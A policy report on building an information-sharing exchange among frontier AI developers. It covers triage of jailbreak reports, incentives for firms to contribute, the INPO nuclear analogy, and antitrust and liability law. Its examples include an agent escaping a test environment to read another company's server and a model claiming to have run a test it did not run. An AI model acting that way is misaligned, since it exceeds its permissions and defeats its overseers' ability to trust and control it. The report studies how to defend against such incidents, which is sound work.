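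**Required fields** should come first, because missing context was the most consistent complaint about AIS. Besides the prompts, models and success rate, a jailbreak report could include a date after which recipients may ignore it unless someone renews it. Like a small version of Takáts's fee, spending ten minutes on the form also discourages careless reports. But the effort must stay small. Some smaller organisations could have emailed reports to AIS but lacked the staff and technology to convert them into its format. An AI exchange should accept reports by email or phone and have the host's staff fill in the form.

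Severity levels work better if the host records confidence separately. An unconfirmed report that a model can help someone make a pathogen may deserve attention before a confirmed report of a minor flaw, but a single combined score could rank it lower. The upgraded version of AIS lets CISA add an "opinion score" based on whether other sources support an item. A host could check senders' severity ratings in the same way.

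A central analyst team saves a lot of work. If six developers each screen the same 400 items a month, they do 2,400 first looks, while a central team does 400. But if each first look has a 10% chance of missing a useful item, a central team would miss one useful item in ten, while six developers whose errors were independent would all miss only one in a million. Real teams share assumptions, so their errors would overlap, but relying on one team is still a risk. Members should therefore be able to search the items the analysts set aside, subject to access limits.

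**Subscriptions** suit an exchange whose members have clearly different jobs. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (IC OIG, 2025), a review by several departments' inspectors general, describes a feed the US Treasury launched in May 2024 that gathers threat information for financial institutions. At an AI developer, the safeguards team might subscribe to reports of jailbreaks and the security team to reports of attempted thefts of model weights. Urgent items should reach their designated recipients regardless of their subscriptions.

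Without **feedback**, a contributor whose reports are useless has no reason to change them. Feedback can be as simple as marking an item "used", "already known" or "could not use", with a reason for the last. AIS participants asked for a better way to give it.

**AI-assisted triage** is attractive because it can do the first review of each report with almost no staff time. It can also merge duplicates and spot missing fields. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported a discussion among the leaders of three ISACs. The health ISAC was exploring AI for faster alerts and daily reports. Pam Lindemoen of the retail ISAC worried that ISACs would lose their members' trust if automated output was poor, and that members would lose track of where information came from and who had altered it. These are experienced people's opinions rather than measurements of how often AI triage goes wrong.

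Using a model to sort reports creates additional problems for an AI exchange. Many of the items are jailbreaks, so the model will be reading text written to manipulate models. Its safeguards may also make it refuse to process the most dangerous items. If one of the members built the model, the others may not trust how it ranks reports about that member's products. The host can reduce these risks by letting the model rank items but not delete them, and by using a second model from a different developer. It can also check the model by mixing in old items of known value and counting how many it ranks highly.

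A new exchange may not need most of these measures. The upper estimate for the narrow government office described earlier is 1,000 reports a year, or about 83 a month, and the team in the example could read them all. Required fields and a few good analysts would be enough. Automated reports from developers' monitoring systems could quickly increase that number, so the host should agree on limits with members before connecting such systems.

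### Weak early signals

Filters may discard the first faint signs of a new danger. In the example, triage misses only 2 of the 20 actionable items, while reading at random misses 15, but the 2 that triage misses may be the most important. People and software learn what is useful from past cases, so they are most likely to reject unfamiliar reports. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse could easily have scored low on a severity scale.

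Reading a random sample of the rejected items recovers few useful ones. If software does the first review, the team has time to read another 44 items a month. Each month's rejected pile holds 344 items, 2 of them useful, so the sample would turn up a useful one about every four months. The sample works better as a check on the filter. Over a year, the team should find about three useful items among the 528 it samples. If it finds ten, the filter is missing many more than estimated.

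The host is more likely to catch weak signals if it compares reports. One developer's note that an agent tried to contact an unfamiliar server during a test may mean nothing, but similar notes from three developers in the same month deserve an investigation. The host may be the only one who can see all three, so it should keep rejected reports and search them again whenever a new kind of incident appears. Analysts should also forward any report that would be very serious if true, even if they doubt it, and mark it as unconfirmed.

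These measures can't recover reports that contributors never send. A contributor who has to prove that an odd event matters may not report it, and the host won't know what it missed. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer, and the separate route for items that fit no category should require very little information.

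## Giving firms a reason to contribute

Most members of Automated Indicator Sharing read what others sent and contributed nothing. A frontier developer could easily do the same, since reading other companies' reports takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about its own work. Contributing a report takes time away from the company's own model. An engineer might spend two days reproducing a jailbreak and removing customers' data from the logs, and most of the benefit would go to other companies. The report may show a rival how far the developer has got, or how its safeguards failed. The company's lawyers may also worry that it will be used against the company in court.

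Kolt and colleagues add that developers may hold back because they cannot be sure their competitors will expose themselves in the same way. Firms also worry about leaks. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to outsiders. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. ISACs were then only a few years old, so the second figure may partly reflect how few companies knew about them.

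### Two models of sharing between companies

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing affects the security spending of two companies. Each would lose an amount *L* in a break-in. Each spends *x* on security, which lowers the chance *P* of a break-in, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each also shares a fraction *θ* of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), which gives its partner the benefit of *θx* in security spending for free. Each company chooses the *x* that minimizes *P* × *L* + *x*, its expected loss plus its spending.

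In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared work protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million without sharing, and both then share half of what they learn. Each cuts its spending to about $6.7 million, because its partner's work supplies the other $3.3 million of protection. Security stays the same, and each company saves a third of its budget.

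Sharing information can raise or lower a company's security, depending on how well the information substitutes for the company's own work. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the company cuts its own security spending by more than its partner's information can make up for. The company is still better off because the savings exceed the increase in its expected losses.

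These savings depend on somebody making the companies share. Gordon and colleagues find that if each company can choose its own *θ*, both choose zero, even though sending information costs nothing in their model. This is because a partner that receives more information does less security work of its own, so it has less to send back. In the example above, a company that stops sharing while its partner continues can cut its spending from $6.7 million to $5 million. The partner now receives nothing in return, so its spending goes back up to $10 million.

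Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each company the full amount of its partner's losses from any break-in. The company would also receive a fixed sum, equal to the loss its partner should expect if both companies shared everything and spent the ideal amount on security. Each would then care about its partner's security as much as its own, and the payments would cancel out on average. But the exchange would have to know how much every company could lose and how its spending changes the chance of a break-in. Nobody could calculate those figures for a jailbreak that might help someone make a weapon.

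Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. They model two companies that sell similar products. The companies first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A company gains customers when it invests in security and loses some when its rival does. It also gains customers when its rival shares information with it, because customers know the two are cooperating and have more confidence in its defences. It can lose customers if the information it shares leaks.

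Under these assumptions, sharing and investment reinforce each other. When one company shares more, its rival can sell more at a higher price, so the rival gains more from further security work. The rival then does more of that work and also shares more. The effect is stronger for larger companies and for products that customers can easily swap for one another, partly because sharing weakens price competition. Customers pay for that part of the gain through higher prices. The companies never share everything, because of the risk of leaks.

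The models' results differ because Gordon and colleagues leave out customers. In their model, a partner's information replaces some of a company's own work, so the company spends less. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the information also brings in sales, which makes the company's own work more valuable. If cooperation put customers off, the companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's model would share nothing either.

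Customers can easily swap one frontier developer's product for another's, which should favour sharing, according to Gal-Or and Ghose's reasoning. But sharing can reassure customers only if they know about it, and the Frontier Model Forum has published very little about what its members exchange. For now, Gordon and colleagues' model probably describes the industry better.

Gal-Or and Ghose also found that companies share less when shared information lowers a rival's costs on every sale, because the rival can then cut its prices. This may matter for AI, since a developer that screens requests with a classifier pays to screen each one. It has little reason to tell rivals how to run a classifier more cheaply. It has less reason to withhold a list of jailbreaks, because the list helps a rival fix a flaw without making its service cheaper to run.

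### A game with six developers

In both models, companies decide only once whether to share, but members of an exchange interact repeatedly and can respond to what the others did last time. The numbers in the following illustrative game are invented.

Six developers each have one item to share in every period. A developer that sends its item loses *c* = 5, which covers staff time, embarrassment and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains *b* = 3. If only one developer contributes, it loses 5 and the others gain 15 between them. If all six contribute, each gains 15 and loses 5, so each is 10 better off. But whatever the others do, a developer is 5 better off keeping its own item back, so if they played only once, nobody would send anything.

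Now suppose the host excludes anyone who fails to contribute, starting in the next period. A developer that holds back gets 15 once and then nothing. One that keeps contributing gets 10 in every period. Which is better depends on *w*, the weight the developer gives to the next period compared with this one. If *w* is 0.5, a gain of 10 next period is worth 5 today. Contributing for good is worth

10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + … = 10/(1 − *w*),

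which is at least 15 when *w* is at least 1/3. With *n* members, the general condition is that *w* must be at least *c*/((*n* − 1)*b*).

This is much harder if the host is slow to exclude a developer that doesn't contribute. If exclusion takes *k* periods, the developer can read without contributing until then, and *wᵏ* must be at least 1/3.

| Periods before exclusion | Lowest weight at which contributing pays |
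|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

The weight reflects doubt about the future as well as impatience. If members see a one-in-four chance each period that the exchange will close or become useless, the weight can't be higher than 0.75, and a delay of four periods is too long. The host therefore has to see quickly who has contributed, though other members don't need to know.

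The threat of exclusion works less well for embarrassing items. If a member loses 14 by sharing an item, the weight must be at least 0.93 even when exclusion is immediate. If it loses more than 15, no threat of exclusion is enough. The public might still need that item badly, because *b* counts only the benefit to members. A developer well ahead of the others may also learn little from them. If it values each item it receives at 1 instead of 3, it loses 5 by sharing and gets back items worth 5 to it. It then gains nothing by staying, though it may be the member the others most want to hear from.

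The game also leaves out honest developers with nothing to report. Suppose each has a useful item in only 70% of months. A rule that excluded members after one silent month would expel about 99% of honest members within a year. Waiting for four silent months in a row would reduce that to about 5%, but would let a free rider read other members' reports for four months. The host can avoid some of this trade-off by letting members declare that they have nothing to send and occasionally checking those declarations against their incident records.

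### Quotas, rewards and deposits

The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which competing security companies exchange data about attacks, requires its members to contribute every day. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014 and formalized it in 2017 with Cisco and Check Point. Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, according to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017). A previously unshared sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, earned 5 points, and each piece of context earned another 10. A member could meet the quota with 2,000 addresses without context, or with 400 addresses that each had two pieces of context. Members cannot pay instead of contributing data, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone*.

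The Alliance had 12 members by late 2017, so some direct competitors will accept a quota. Its president, Michael Daniel, used that year's WannaCry attack to illustrate the benefit. Members compared notes and quickly realised that none of them had seen it spread by email, while others were still searching for the emails. This is the Alliance's own account of its success. Security companies also have an advantage over AI developers, because their products automatically collect thousands of signs of attacks.

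A frontier developer may find only a few serious flaws a month, so a monthly quota would encourage filler reports. Staff could split one jailbreak into three reports or send trivial variations of an old one. Worse, a team that found two jailbreaks in March might hold one until April to meet that month's quota, leaving other developers' models exposed in the meantime.

A safer rule would require each member, at a minimum, to test every shared jailbreak on its own models within a set time and report the result. Members with no discoveries of their own could still comply, and the deadline would prevent members from saving up results for later. Some might test carelessly, so the host should repeat a sample of the tests on models it can access.

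**Access tied to contribution** can help enforce this duty. If a member does not respond, the host can withhold analysis and test datasets, but not urgent warnings, which weakens the penalty. If urgent warnings make up a third of the value in the six-developer game, an excluded developer still receives 5 per period, and the weight needed to make contributing worthwhile rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

**Anonymised submission** reduces embarrassment, though less than it would in a large industry. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may be able to infer which developer sent a report from the tests it describes. With only six members, there would be few candidates. To make identification harder, the host can remove version numbers and distinctive scores, and combine similar items from several members before sending them out. The host must still know who sent each item so that it can identify free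 riders.

**Analysis returned to contributors** gives them something they could not produce alone. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an executive at the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explains that a station with three reactors, such as Oconee, can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare its plants with the whole industry. An AI host could similarly tell each developer how well its models resisted the past quarter's jailbreaks compared with the median member. This reward is easy to limit to contributors, because the host cannot compare a developer that sends no results.

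**A refundable bond**, which Kolt and colleagues propose, would make developers pay a deposit before joining. They would get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Each developer would know that its competitors had also put money at risk, which would ease the fear of being the only one to share. In the six-developer game, an instalment of 5 for each contribution would cover the full cost of making it, so even a developer that cared nothing about the future would lose nothing by contributing. Covering twelve periods would require a deposit of 60, and the incentive would end with the last instalment unless members paid in more.

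Kolt and colleagues do not suggest a deposit amount or say who would judge good faith. A small deposit would matter little to companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computers. Judging good faith is harder, because refunds based on the number of items a member shares would encourage filler again, and a host that depends on its members' fees may hesitate to keep a member's money. It would be better to base refunds on duties that are easy to check, such as reporting test results on time and letting the host inspect incident records.

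### How INPO kept every operator taking part

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) continuously since the industry founded it in 1979, although membership is voluntary. The founders believed that one company's accident could ruin all of them. They had just seen the accident at Three Mile Island, after which the industry cancelled 100 planned plants, according to a presentation by a former nuclear executive (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*).

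INPO also gathers information by visiting each plant about every two years, according to its chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A full peer review team has roughly 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other operators. They watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and the plant's use of lessons from elsewhere. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5. The team may find an event that the plant never reported, and the visiting staff take ideas back to their own plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

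After a visit, INPO briefs the operator's chief executive on the results in person. If the operator does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the operator's chief executive, and then with its board. The last step is to suspend the operator's membership. Wallace adds that INPO's pressure can lead an operator to shut down a plant or replace its executives. Michael Morris, chairman of the plant owner American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

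Insurance attaches financial consequences to these conversations. Many operators belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, and have told INPO to give it their evaluation reports. A poor evaluation can raise an operator's premiums. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stated that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that federal nuclear liability law gave each operator a direct interest in the others' safety by making them insure one another.

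The NRC has its own inspectors and can enforce its rules, while INPO holds operators to standards that often go beyond those rules. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, but if it learns of a violation that an operator should have reported, it tells the operator's managers and makes sure the NRC hears about it if they don't act.

INPO did not start with all this authority. According to Wallace, some members challenged it during its first five years, and after senior executives reviewed the organization, it had more power and demanded more accountability. An exchange can therefore gain authority after it opens, so settling every rule in advance is less important. But INPO's basic purpose was clear from the beginning.

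Most accounts of INPO's success come from INPO itself or from people who ran nuclear companies, and they do not show how much of it came from peer review rather than insurance or regulation. New reactor companies offer a rough comparison, because they expect to face the same regulator but most do not yet have a plant to insure or lose. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Several may still join, so this is only weak evidence that the pressure to participate depends on having an operating business at stake.

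### Which of these conditions AI has

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident harms the rest | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Uncertain |
| Competitors inspect one another | About every two years | Not part of the Forum's agreement |
| Chief executives put pressure on their peers | Through INPO's board, briefings and yearly conference | No comparable routine |
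| Insurers use the results | Yes | No comparable arrangement |
| A regulator stands behind the system | Yes, with its own inspectors | Narrow state laws, EU rules and occasional federal action |
| Few enough members to watch | 22 | 6 in the Forum |

The small number of developers is an advantage, because a host can get to know six companies well. But developers compete far more directly than nuclear operators do. An AI developer can win a rival's customers within days, while American utilities compete with one another only in some areas. According to NRC's report, INPO also bars its members from using its information to gain a competitive advantage.

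A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all developers, which gives them a reason to help each other avoid one. But the US government's order over Fable 5 restricted only Anthropic's models, and rivals could keep selling theirs. A developer that expects the government to respond to the next crisis the same way has less reason to help a competitor avoid it.

Chief executives get involved in AI safety incidents, as Amazon's reportedly did over Fable 5, but they have no routine for holding their peers to account. The exchange could brief each member's chief executive twice a year on unanswered items and late repairs, and report persistent failures to the company's board.

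Peer review would be harder to copy in full, since no developer will let a rival's engineers examine its training methods. A narrower review could work, in which two engineers on loan to the host visit a member for a few days, choose ten shared items, and check its records to see what staff did with each. They could also look for incidents that the member should have shared. They would report only to the host and the member's chief executive.

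Insurance will probably be the hardest condition to reproduce, because the largest developers can afford to cover many of their own losses. Customers may be able to apply similar pressure. A bank or government department that buys access to frontier models could ask for a yearly letter from the host confirming that the developer met its duties. The letter would not disclose what the developer shared, but a developer without one could lose sales. It would also let customers know which developers cooperate, a condition of Gal-Or and Ghose's result.

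## Protecting participants from legal and regulatory harm

A developer's lawyers may stop its engineers from sharing a report. Suppose an agent gets out of a test environment and reads files on another company's server, and the engineers want to tell five rival developers and a government agency what went wrong. A cautious lawyer would worry that exchanging information with rivals could break antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Anyone the agent harmed could use the report in court, and a journalist could get the agency's copy through a public-records request. The report could also reveal a trade secret to a rival or give a regulator grounds for a penalty.

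The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all five dangers, but only for information about cyberattacks. Most of what AI developers need to tell one another probably falls outside it.

### Which exchanges between rivals are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. They condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output *per se*, meaning regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue, but private parties bring most cases, and those who win collect three times their losses.

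Sharing a safety finding would normally fall under the rule of reason in antitrust law. The antitrust risk rises as the information gets closer to what companies compete on, and further if the companies agree on how to respond. The ratings below are only estimates of this risk.

| What members do | Antitrust risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Send a working jailbreak and its fix | Low | Limit it to safeguards teams |
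| Explain how an agent escaped a test | Low | Leave out product plans |
| Name accounts suspected of misuse | Moderate, because a joint refusal to serve someone can be an illegal boycott | Each member decides alone whether to block |
| Describe an unreleased model and its launch date | High | Send the finding to a government evaluator |
| Compare prices or the cost of running safeguards | High | Do not share |
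| Agree to delay a release | Very high, possibly illegal *per se* | Ask the government to require the delay |

Felstead's analysis of pauses in AI development shows that the antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A developer that pauses on its own initiative runs little risk. If several developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a danger test, a court could treat the contract as an output restriction. They would have a somewhat better argument if each separately hired the same independent auditor and promised to pause when the auditor told it to. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law. An exchange should therefore circulate warnings and let each member choose its response.

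An agreement made with good motives may still violate antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection of antitrust experts' views, said this case may rule out weighing safety against lost competition.

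### Why government clearance comes too late

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, before they start working together. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a reply often takes months, while a spreading jailbreak may need a response within a day. Companies can also notify the government of joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but that procedure suits formal contracts better than phone calls between engineers.

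A host could avoid some of the delay by seeking clearance for its charter before opening. The request would list the classes of information, the recipients and the use restrictions, so later items within those limits would not need a new review. The Justice Department cleared a cybersecurity exchange for electricity companies this way in 2000. However, in a clearance letter the department only states what it intends to do, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

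General guidance is scarce. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. DLA Piper (2026) notes that they had already withdrawn health-care policy statements that created safe harbours for some information sharing. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and the FTC listed "information and data sharing" among the subjects. The agencies had not replaced the guidelines when the Chamber published its experts' views in November. Most of the experts opposed an exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance.

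It is hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law prevents. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns. It also cites Meserole's testimony that Forum members had been conservative even in discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. But the article was written by people from the Law Reform Institute who had developed their own proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of the current bill. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and the Forum's six members did sign their agreement under existing law.

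### The 2026 bill and the fear of collusion

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow two things:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about six listed risks, in good faith and exclusively for security purposes.
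2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

The six risks are theft or hostile use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of the ability to oversee or stop an AI system; self-improvement that could lead to any of these; and vulnerability to certain kinds of unauthorised access. A jailbreak that gives help with a nerve agent would qualify, and an agent's escape from a test probably would, but a model that encourages users' delusions would not.

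The bill's antitrust exemption is a defence for which a company would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose, so a lawsuit could still put it through years of document requests. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The bill covers only antitrust law, so it would not stop an injured person from suing or a regulator from using what companies share.

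Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. A few days later, Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while lobbying for rules that keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call Amodei's request a ruse. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google among that bill's backers, but also the health sector's ISAC.

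The slowdown proposal has already led to a lawsuit. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs, who filed on 18 September, argue that slower progress would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four consumers built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Whatever its merits, the case shows why guidance from federal agencies would not fully reassure a company's lawyers.

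Most of the criticism concerns the bill's second exemption, which covers agreements to slow down and is much easier to abuse than the first, which covers warnings about jailbreaks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but would not have to wait for an answer. The department could ask a court to stop the delay, but the public could not see the notice, so customers might never know that several companies had agreed to hold back a product.

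Congress could pass the first exemption alone. Companies that discovered a common danger would then need the government to order a joint delay, which would be slower than agreeing among themselves but would leave an elected government responsible for the decision. The bill's list of exchanges that the exemption does not protect includes price and cost information. Congress should add customer lists and future competitive plans, which the 2015 Act also names.

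A US exemption would not bind other countries. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that European enforcers may be reluctant to grant a similar one. An exchange with European members would need separate legal advice.

### What the 2015 Act covers

The 2015 Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious server or a method of getting past a security control, and the measures they use to defend themselves. If they follow its rules, they receive five protections:

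- **Antitrust:** exchanging indicators or helping one another against a cyber threat does not violate antitrust law.
- **Civil liability:** courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.
- **Public records:** indicators that companies give the federal government are exempt from federal and state disclosure laws.
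- **Trade secrets:** giving material to the federal government does not waive their protection.
- **Regulation:** federal and state agencies may not use the indicators to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities, although the indicators may inform cybersecurity rules.

The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat fits some AI dangers much better than others. It covers actions that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data, but excludes those that only violate consumer terms of service.

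| Information about | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An attempt to steal model weights | Yes |
| An agent that enters another company's server | Probably the technical traces, but not the training or testing mistakes behind the intrusion |
| A jailbreak that produces working attack code | Unclear for the prompt, more likely for signs of the resulting attack |
| A jailbreak that gives help with a nerve agent | Probably not, since nobody is attacking an information system |
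| A dangerous biological capability found in testing | No |
| Distillation through false accounts | Unclear, partly because of the terms-of-service exclusion |

Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover current AI risks. This conclusion is too sweeping for theft and hacking but broadly right for the other risks. Legislators could expand the Act's definition or copy its five protections into a separate law for AI.

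Either way, developers need a law they can rely on. The 2015 Act was due to expire after ten years, and it first lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". A stopgap passed in September 2026 keeps the Act in force until 11 December. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it only until 19 March, the government's next funding deadline.

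Industry groups want Congress to renew the cyber information-sharing law until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

The Act still protects sharing that occurred before a lapse, but not sharing during one. An exchange that relies on the Act should decide in advance what members will do if the Act expires. For example, they might keep sending one another jailbreaks under their contract, but remove all account details and give government agencies only a summary.

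### Lawsuits, public records and trade secrets

A developer is most at risk of civil liability when it knows about a fault and does not fix it. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model helps users plan attacks on hospital software, and someone uses the model for such an attack in June. The hospital's lawyers could use the March report to prove that the developer knew. Any company that received the report and whose model had the same flaw would have a similar problem, so joining the exchange could increase a company's liability even if it never sent anything.

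Members can agree not to sue one another, but their contract cannot stop an outside party, such as a hospital, from suing. US evidence rules generally bar using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but they do not exclude a warning the developer received before the injury. A lawyer's advice about the warning may be privileged, although sharing that advice with rivals can end the privilege. A developer's most dependable protection is to act on the warning and record why its response was reasonable. Developers can also share facts and test results without speculating about who was to blame.

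Public-records law may apply to a report once a company sends it to a government. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, but a requester can dispute whether an account of an agent's misbehaviour is commercial, and state laws differ. Labelling the report confidential helps but does not guarantee that it will be exempt. Governments can also choose to publish material, as Australia's did with its messages about the Medicare breach. A company should assume that a government may publish its report, and leave out details that the agency does not need.

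Meetings with officials raise a similar problem. US law usually requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and make their records available. From 2006, an exemption for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials privately discuss weaknesses in power grids and other vital systems. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, and a council called ANCHOR-CI has since replaced it.

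AI developers had no sector of their own under CIPAC. Before relying on ANCHOR-CI, they should check that its founding terms include them and that those terms keep meetings and records private. Even if meetings are private, antitrust law would still apply to developers, and a court could still demand their notes.

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally meets this test. If a recipient publishes the secret, however, the owner may be able to sue but not to restore its secrecy. It is also hard to prove that a rival's engineers used what they read, since they may have had the same idea independently. Recipients, in turn, risk being accused of theft when they release something similar. Both sides are safer if only safeguards staff receive the shared information, the host logs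 who opened it, and the sender omits training methods.

### Regulators and the duty to report

A member that reports its own mistake to a regulator may be providing evidence for a fine. Keeping regulators out of the exchange does not remove this risk, because an agency could demand records from the organization that hosts it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits the use of shared cyber threat indicators in enforcement actions, but no comparable federal law protects a member's account of a badly designed safety test.

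A reasonable rule would let officials use a developer's report to prevent serious harm, but require independent evidence before they impose a fine. If a developer reported that its model could help someone release a pathogen, for example, officials should be able to restrict access to the model. A complete ban on regulatory use of reports would go too far because it would prevent this.

Taking part in an exchange can also create legal risk under reporting laws. The Illinois law usually requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If an engineer ticks a box marked "model deceived its developers" on the host's form, a regulator could later use the form to argue that the company knew of a reportable incident that day, even if the engineer only meant that the model gave a false answer in a test. To reduce this risk, the company's lawyers may review every form before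 it goes out, which would delay urgent warnings.

Recipients could face the same problem. If a developer receives a warning, tests its own model and finds the same fault, that knowledge may trigger a legal deadline.

The host can reduce the risk by asking participants to describe what they observed instead of assigning it a legal category. "The model reported that it had run a test when the log shows it had not" is more useful to other engineers than a legal label, and less likely to be mistaken for a legal admission. Legislators can help by stating that sending or receiving an item does not itself trigger a duty to report. The event described may still trigger that duty, and the company must then report it by the usual deadline, so that sharing an incident with competitors does not excuse a developer from telling the authorities.

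### Pilots and hospitals

Aviation and medicine have both tried to protect people who report mistakes. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System mainly limits penalties, while patient safety organisations keep certain documents out of court.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Patient safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | Hospitals and other care providers |
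| Protection | No fine or licence suspension from the aviation regulator, the FAA | A privilege that keeps safety reports and analysis out of most legal proceedings |
| Main conditions | An unintentional violation, reported within ten days, with no crime, accident or lack of competence, and no FAA finding of another violation in the previous five years | The hospital prepares the material for the safety organisation and keeps it apart from ordinary records |
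| What remains available | Evidence that the FAA gets elsewhere | Patient records and facts from other sources |

The FAA started the aviation programme in 1975 and transferred it to NASA the next year, largely because pilots were reluctant to report their own violations to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the pilot's name from the report, then sends the pilot a dated slip. If the FAA later discovers the violation, the pilot can use the slip to avoid the penalty, although the FAA can still record the violation. NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential, and refers them to the authorities.

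The system has received two million reports, but this does not prove that people file because of immunity. Some pilots file whenever they think they may have broken a rule, as a precaution against penalties. Few companies joined the similar system for railways, so confidentiality and protection from punishment were not enough there.

A 2005 law created the patient safety privilege. A hospital sends reports and analysis to a federally listed organisation, which compares them with other reports and returns advice. A court can release privileged material in a criminal case only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

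In 2019, the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with such an organisation. About 80% of these hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent later incidents, but this was their own assessment. The other 41% did not work with one despite the legal privilege.

Some of their doubts were about the law itself. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that the privilege did not cover information that state law required hospitals to put in incident reports. Florida's supreme court ruled similarly in 2017, partly because the state constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical mistakes. Under federal guidance, hospitals should keep the records they need for outside reporting requirements separate from privileged analysis. A hospital that puts an incident report in the wrong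 file may therefore have to hand it over.

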